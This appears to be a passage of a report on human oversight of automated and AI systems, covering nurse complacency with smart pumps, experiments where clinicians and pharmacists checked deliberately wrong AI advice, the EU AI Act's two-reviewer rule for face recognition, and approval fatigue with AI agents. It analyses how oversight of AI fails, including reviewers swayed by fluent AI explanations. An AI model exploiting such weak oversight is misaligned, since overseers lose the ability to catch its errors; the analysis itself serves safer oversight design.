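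A hospital employee who worked in education said of a pump that adjusts insulin automatically, "I worry that people will become complacent, trust it too much, whatever." The employee imagined staff looking at the other pumps and assuming that this one was doing its job. The employee also asked when the pump would raise an alarm if a patient's blood sugar did not fall. It might keep increasing the insulin to six, eight or 12 millilitres an hour, and a nurse who trusted it might not notice until the alarm sounded.

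An intensive-care nurse doubted that adjusting pump rates automatically would save more than a few seconds. Nurses look at the pumps while they assess the patient, and use both to decide what to do next. On this account, changing the rate by hand gives a nurse a reason to look at the patient, and a pump that changes its own rate removes that reason. One of the developers thought nurses would become more like operators in a nuclear control room, who mostly watch. Swain and Guttmann noted long ago in their handbook that such operators are poor at noticing rare faults.

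Another nurse, who had not yet worked with one of these pumps, asked who would be accountable if a patient died because a drug had stopped and the pump had given no warning. The nurse expected to be blamed, because "it's still my patient". That expectation might protect against diffusion of responsibility, since a nurse alone with a pump has no colleague to share the duty with. ISMP, however, thinks that people hand some of their responsibility to machines as well as to colleagues.

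None of these people had used the pump, because it didn't exist. The interviews, which lasted 20 to 45 minutes, recorded what people expected, so they can't show whether, or how quickly, nurses would become complacent.

### Doctors and pharmacists checking AI advice

Since then, researchers have measured how clinicians respond to wrong advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 intensive-care doctors treat six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system and could revise their own. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

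The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out, compared with 29% of the safe ones. They either said they would stop the recommendation or asked for a senior opinion in 92% of the unsafe cases, leaving about six of the 76 with neither safeguard. A researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried to persuade each doctor to change their mind in one of the unsafe cases. Only two doctors, both junior, did so.

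Eye-tracking worked for half of the doctors. They looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but no more at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with the one they had already chosen. The experiment resembles an independent double check in that each doctor chose a dose before seeing the AI's.

Those conditions made it easier for the doctors to spot unsafe recommendations. The unsafe doses were extreme, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, nobody was in a hurry, and the doctors knew that the system hadn't been tested on new patients. It would be much harder to notice a pump's error if it gave slightly too much insulin once a month.

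In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of filled pill bottles with a reference picture of the right drug. Each checked 100 bottles unaided and 100 with AI help. The AI showed half of them only whether the pills matched, and showed the rest how certain it was as well. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

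| | No AI | AI shows match only | AI also shows certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, and the AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, but the AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, and the AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, but the AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The second row shows whether the pharmacists became complacent, because there the patient is safe only if the pharmacist contradicts the AI. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the figures for the two kinds of AI correspond to 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects against bad advice, but a difference of two decisions is too small to support that. Across both kinds of AI, the pharmacists caught 48 of the 60 wrong drugs that the AI had approved, or 80%, which is almost the same as without help.

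The AI's false rejections had a clearer effect. Pharmacists would normally accept about 95% of correct drugs, but they rejected many more of them when the AI objected. This is bias, since they had the right picture in front of them, but it errs on the safe side and mostly wastes time.

Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, analysed recordings from the same experiment and also found little sign of complacency in where the pharmacists looked. They looked at the photograph of the pills as often with AI help as without it, and for longer when the advice was wrong. Given the robot experiment, though, how often they looked is only weak evidence that they stayed vigilant.

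The pharmacists had good reason to stay alert, because the researchers deliberately chose cases that lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to 79%, so about one recommendation in five was wrong. ISMP cites research suggesting that people question a machine less once they think it is right at least 70% of the time. In a real pharmacy, the AI would make so few errors that a pharmacist might stop expecting them.

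*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

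The difference between the tasks may explain much of the gap. A pharmacist can see whether two pills match, and a doctor can see that a dose is absurd, but a mammogram often leaves room for doubt, and a suggestion can sway the reader's judgement. Most checks in intensive care are clear-cut, like the first two. Checks that need judgement, such as whether a dose suits this patient today, are more like reading a mammogram, and a confident automated suggestion may do more harm there.

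All of these experiments were short, and nobody has yet measured how carefully nurses check a reliable machine after a year of using it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, found that few studies discussed how clinicians lose skills or lose touch with a patient's condition when a system does the work, and none tracked these effects systematically over time.

### How a machine differs from a colleague

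In a double check, both nurses can become less vigilant, but a machine detects errors at the same rate whether or not somebody checks after it. When a person checks after a machine, the two together therefore do at least as well as the machine alone, unless the person rejects a correct result.

On a ward, however, the machine often comes second. The nurse programs the pump and the pump checks the dose against its limits. If she checks less carefully because she trusts the pump, the outcome depends on how many of the extra errors it can catch. Let $d$ be the share of errors she finds when she relies on nobody, $x$ the lower share she finds when she counts on the pump, and $c$ the share of the remaining errors that the pump stops. The pump makes up for her lapse only if

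$$c \geq 1-\frac{1-d}{1-x}.$$

If the nurse catches 60% of errors instead of 80%, as in the earlier examples, the pump must stop at least half of the errors she misses to make up for the drop. A pump that checks only for extreme doses may not manage that. If it stops a quarter, then of 100 faulty infusions, 40 get past the nurse and 30 reach the patient, compared with 20 if she had worked carefully without the pump's check. Barcode scanning catches most wrong drugs and wrong patients, so a nurse who relies on it for those two checks adds little risk, as long as she doesn't also rely on it for the pump rate.

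The other difference is that an automated safeguard can repeat the same error. A nurse who misreads a heparin label harms one patient, and the next nurse will probably read it correctly. If a pharmacist enters the wrong strength for a heparin bag in the pump library, every nurse who selects that bag will give the wrong dose until somebody notices. A second nurse who looks only at the pump screen will not catch the error, because she will see the same number. She would have to check the bag. In the Dilantin case, too, the cabinet would have offered diltiazem again the next evening.

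A machine's errors are also easier to correct because they repeat. A hospital that finds a wrong entry can fix it once for everyone, but it can't fix a nurse's slips in advance. It can also tell nurses exactly what a pump doesn't check, which it can't do for a tired colleague. According to Patient Safety Solutions, ISMP's Canadian counterpart recommends letting trainees experience a machine's failures. That should help for the same reason that seeing a colleague's mistakes seems to make people check that colleague's work properly.

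Warning people about an automated system's limitations may not be enough to keep them watching it. Sujan and colleagues describe a study in which people were trained on a self-driving car's limitations before using it. Within a week they relied on it and spent most of the journey reading or looking at their phones. A pump that learns would be even harder to supervise, because its behaviour could change after nurses had learned its faults.

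## Does adding human reviewers make an AI system safer?

A smart pump checks a nurse's work, but with many other AI systems people check the machine's work. An organisation worried about the machine's mistakes may ask for two people to check instead of one, as hospitals did with dangerous drugs. The European Union requires this by law for one kind of AI. The rule resembles a double check but omits several of the features that make a double check independent.

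### Two people for every match

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing camera images of their faces with a database. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats these systems as high-risk. Article 14(5), in the text adopted by the Council of the EU, bars anyone who uses such a system from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

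Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned people, and two staff members must each confirm the match before security turns the visitor away. Either of them can prevent this by refusing to confirm it, just as one nurse's doubt should stop an infusion.

The rule is less demanding than it first appears because of a recital, one of the introductory notes that explain the law's aims. Under the recital, the two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system's log to record the two verifications automatically.

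The rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. That could be a large gap, since police and border guards are obvious users of face recognition. Another part of the Act bars exempt police forces that use "real-time" identification from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output, but it doesn't set how many people must look at the match.

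Nobody has to follow the two-person rule yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date that the law firm Cuatrecasas gives for high-risk systems in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Nine days earlier, the EU published the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems and left Article 14 unchanged. Systems already in use by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that installs face recognition in 2027 might therefore never have to follow the rule.

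### The rule beside an independent double check

| | Independent double check of a drug | Article 14(5) |
|---|---|---|
| What each person starts from | The order and the bag, from which she works out the rate | A match that the system has already made |
| Who sees whose answer | Neither nurse, until both have finished | The two must verify "separately", but Article 14 doesn't forbid showing one the other's answer |
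| Who signs | Usually both nurses | The log must identify both people |
| Who gets feedback | Usually nobody | Nobody has to |
| How often there is an error to find | In a minority of doses, and seldom a dangerous one | Depends on the system and the place; the provider must state its accuracy |
| What stops the action | One nurse's objection | One person's refusal to confirm |

Article 14 doesn't explain what "separately" means, so a colleague could look at the stadium match a minute after the first reviewer, with "confirmed" already on the screen, and the log would still contain two verifications. Hospitals have had the same problem. In Sydney, hardly any of the required checks were independent. An inspector who counted log entries would probably find near-perfect compliance, as hospitals did when they counted signatures.

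The log must identify the reviewers and record when the system was in use, which database it searched and which image led to the match. The Act doesn't require it to record how long each reviewer looked, or what each concluded before hearing from the other. Being named in a log may make a reviewer feel accountable, but Article 14 doesn't require the individual feedback that kept people from loafing in the Berlin study, so nobody has to tell reviewers which matches they got wrong.

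The AI system also primes both reviewers by labelling the two photographs as a match. A nurse can calculate 14.4 before she looks at the pump, but the reviewers have nothing to work out before they see the system's answer. Showing each reviewer several similar faces, without marking the system's choice, and asking them to pick one or none would be closer to the nurse's calculation. The Act allows this but doesn't require it.

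Even reviewers who never see each other's answers may miss the same errors. The system searches a database for the face most like the visitor's, so its wrong matches will often be people who look like the visitor. If one reviewer mistakes the two photographs for the same person, the other may well do so too. The second reviewer then adds less protection, as when two nurses misread the same label.

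How often reviewers see a false match depends on where the cameras are. Suppose 100,000 people walk past, 10 of them are on the list, and the system recognises nine of those. If it also wrongly flags one person in every 1,000, reviewers see about 100 false matches and nine true ones. They will get used to saying no and may dismiss a real match. If it wrongly flags only one person in 100,000, they see one false match among ten and will get used to saying yes. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but reviewers also need to know how many listed people are likely to pass to judge how likely a match is to be correct.

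Adding a second reviewer also means more true matches are wrongly rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they reject almost 10%.

### Who feels responsible when the machine helps?

People can feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine, as well as when they share it with a colleague. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how help from an AI system affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. Thirty seconds in, a problem such as bad weather arose and a sound signalled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and participants had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all.

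A simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. One group could choose from all six actions, and the others from four, two or one. On the first nine flights, the right action was always among the available ones. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to judge. They rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were for the crash.

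People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, and the effect was large. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Participants with two, four or six options didn't differ reliably from each other. All groups rated the developer's responsibility about the same. Faas and colleagues write in their summary that the AI's share didn't change either, but their results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

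A reviewer who must confirm a face match also has only one proposal to accept or reject. Rejecting the drone's last option left the drone in trouble, and participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. But refusing to confirm a match stops the action, so the reviewer has a real choice as long as managers accept refusals. Having a real choice seems to be what kept the other groups feeling responsible.

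The experiment had one overseer at a time, so it can't show whether two overseers would each feel even less responsible. It also measured the feeling of responsibility only once, after a crash that hurt nobody. In the simulated chemical plant in Berlin, people with a partner felt about as responsible as people working alone but checked less. Support that preserves people's sense of responsibility may therefore not keep them vigilant.

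### Oversight on paper

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally reviews a system's output but has no practical way to judge it independently. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or a reason to object. Their paper is a perspective article without new data, so it doesn't show how common this is, but the description would fit the junior nurse who says "yup, yup" without looking at the prescription.

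In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions for effective human oversight. The overseer must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. Being in control includes being able to pay attention. They argue that if overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight stops working, however willing the person is.

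Adding a second reviewer doesn't make up for information or time that both reviewers lack. If the stadium's staff see only the word "match" and not the camera image, two of them will miss every false match, just as one would. If each reviewer has ten seconds for a comparison that needs a minute, it may be better to give one person more time than to add another hurried reviewer.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends spreading oversight over several people, mainly by giving them different jobs. In its example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist handling the patient reviews each result, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy over time. These people should miss different errors, because nobody can see a slow decline in accuracy from a single scan.

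Layers like these don't back each other up in the way that two nurses are meant to. If the radiologist overlooks a bleed, the safety officer will notice months later at best, too late for that patient. The English wards that split each drug check between two nurses had the same weakness. Gaube and colleagues want organisations to assign each task explicitly, which should also make people less likely to assume that someone else is looking.

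Kasneci and Kasneci propose testing whether reviewers are doing anything by recording the average time per case, how often reviewers overrule the system, and how many deliberately planted errors they find. Time is a weak measure, as the robot experiment suggested. The overruling rate is ambiguous because, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out, reviewers may approve most cases either because the system is good or because the review is a formality. Planted errors measure detection directly, and an organisation could also use them to give reviewers individual feedback, as a hospital could in a training simulation.

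### Has anyone tested two reviewers against one?

The obvious experiment is to plant errors in AI output, give the same output to people who work alone and to people who know somebody else will also check it, and compare how many errors each person and each pair finds. Such experiments are hard to find for current AI systems. Researchers have compared groups and individuals taking advice from AI, but discussing an answer as a group is different from two people checking it separately.

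The closest recent comparison, in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), is very small. Four people supervised an AI-written critique of one research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original human reviewers at a machine-learning conference had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are close, 5.25 and 5.75, but the four people who had read the same critique agreed much more. One explanation offered in the 2026 paper is that the critique anchored them all near the borderline. If so, four reviewers added little more than one would have. But with only four people and one rated paper, the agreement could be due to chance.

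*ReproBridge* (2026), a paper on making machine-learning research reproducible, includes a protocol in which two people check the same selected AI outcomes. Both must trace a measurement back to the original evidence and endorse the final verdict and the reasons for it. If they can't agree, nobody may present the case as settled. These rules are sensible, but the protocol doesn't compare two reviewers with one, so it can't show whether the second one helps.

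The best available evidence still comes from the Berlin experiments, in which pairs monitored an automated system simpler than modern AI. Applying findings about nurses to people who review AI output is an inference, and some parts of it seem more reliable than others.

### Where nurses are a good guide

When errors are rare, radiologists and baggage screeners become more likely to decide that nothing is wrong, and people who check an AI system are probably no different. This problem gets worse as the system becomes more reliable.

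Sharing responsibility is also likely to make people who review an AI system less careful, since the Berlin students who put in less effort had little in common with nurses beyond having a partner. The size of the effect is much less certain, and probably depends on whether reviewers work at the same time or one after another.

The AI system takes the place of the nurse who prepares the drug. It can't become careless, but the people who configure it can if they rely on the reviewers, as a first checker can rely on her colleague. Suppose a stadium's system makes 100 false matches a month and its one reviewer catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. With two reviewers who each catch 60%, and whose misses are unrelated, 16 get through. If the manager then feels safe enough to loosen the system's settings, so that it finds more banned visitors but also makes 150 false matches, 24 get through.

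### More output than anyone can check

Reviewing an AI system may involve far more decisions than giving drugs. An AI agent carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files or running code, and often asks its user to approve them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who see one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. If an agent asked for approval 200 times a day and a second reviewer spent eight minutes on each request, about the time a double check added in Michigan, the second reviews would take more than 26 hours. In practice both reviewers would spend only a few seconds on each request.

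Hospitals faced a smaller version of this problem, and ISMP advised them to do fewer checks and to do them properly. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a similar approach for AI. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need confirmation from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk ones would need independent verification.

Somebody, or some software, has to decide which outputs people will see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on this routing as well as on competent reviewers, although it didn't test the reviewers. Suppose that half of a system's errors reach a reviewer who finds 80% of them, so the organisation catches 40%. Adding a second, fully independent reviewer of the same outputs raises that to 48%. Sending the one reviewer three-quarters of the errors instead raises it to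 60%. The *ReproBridge* protocol guards against bad routing by having both people examine outcomes that the automated checkers did not flag. Article 14(5) covers only matches, so it doesn't require anyone to look for people the system failed to recognise.

### Answers that two people can't judge

A nurse can check a pump rate by calculating the one correct value without the pump, but much of what AI systems produce, such as long documents and computer code, has no single correct version to compare it with. Mitchell and colleagues describe studies in which experienced programmers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests, and trusted an agent's plan to describe accurately what it would do. Two programmers who take the same shortcut will miss the same errors, even if they work separately. A second reviewer with different training would help more, just as a pharmacist adds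 more to a nurse's check than another nurse from the same unit does. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who rely on AI for a task gradually lose the skill they need to check it, in which case both reviewers would become less able to find errors.

AI systems can also be more persuasive than a colleague. A nurse who says "Heparin at 28.8, all right?" passes on only a number. A chatbot asked for the same rate might add a fluent explanation of why 28.8 is correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a fluent style as a sign of accuracy. If both reviewers read the same convincing explanation, their misses could be much more correlated than those of two nurses who work from the order.

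The mammogram experiment shows how little a second person might add. When the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly. If two of them worked separately, made unrelated mistakes, and needed only one correct rating between them, they would get about 36% right. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, they would get about 28%. One very experienced reader got 45.5%, so on these figures a hospital would do better with one expert than with two beginners, although the expert would still be wrong more than half the time.

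Independent checks are easier to arrange in software than on a ward. A nurse who asks a colleague for a check can hardly avoid showing her the syringe and the pump, but a computer can hide the first reviewer's answer from the second. It can also mix planted errors into the queue, so a company could compare how many its reviewers catch alone and in pairs before deciding whether to pay for a second reviewer.
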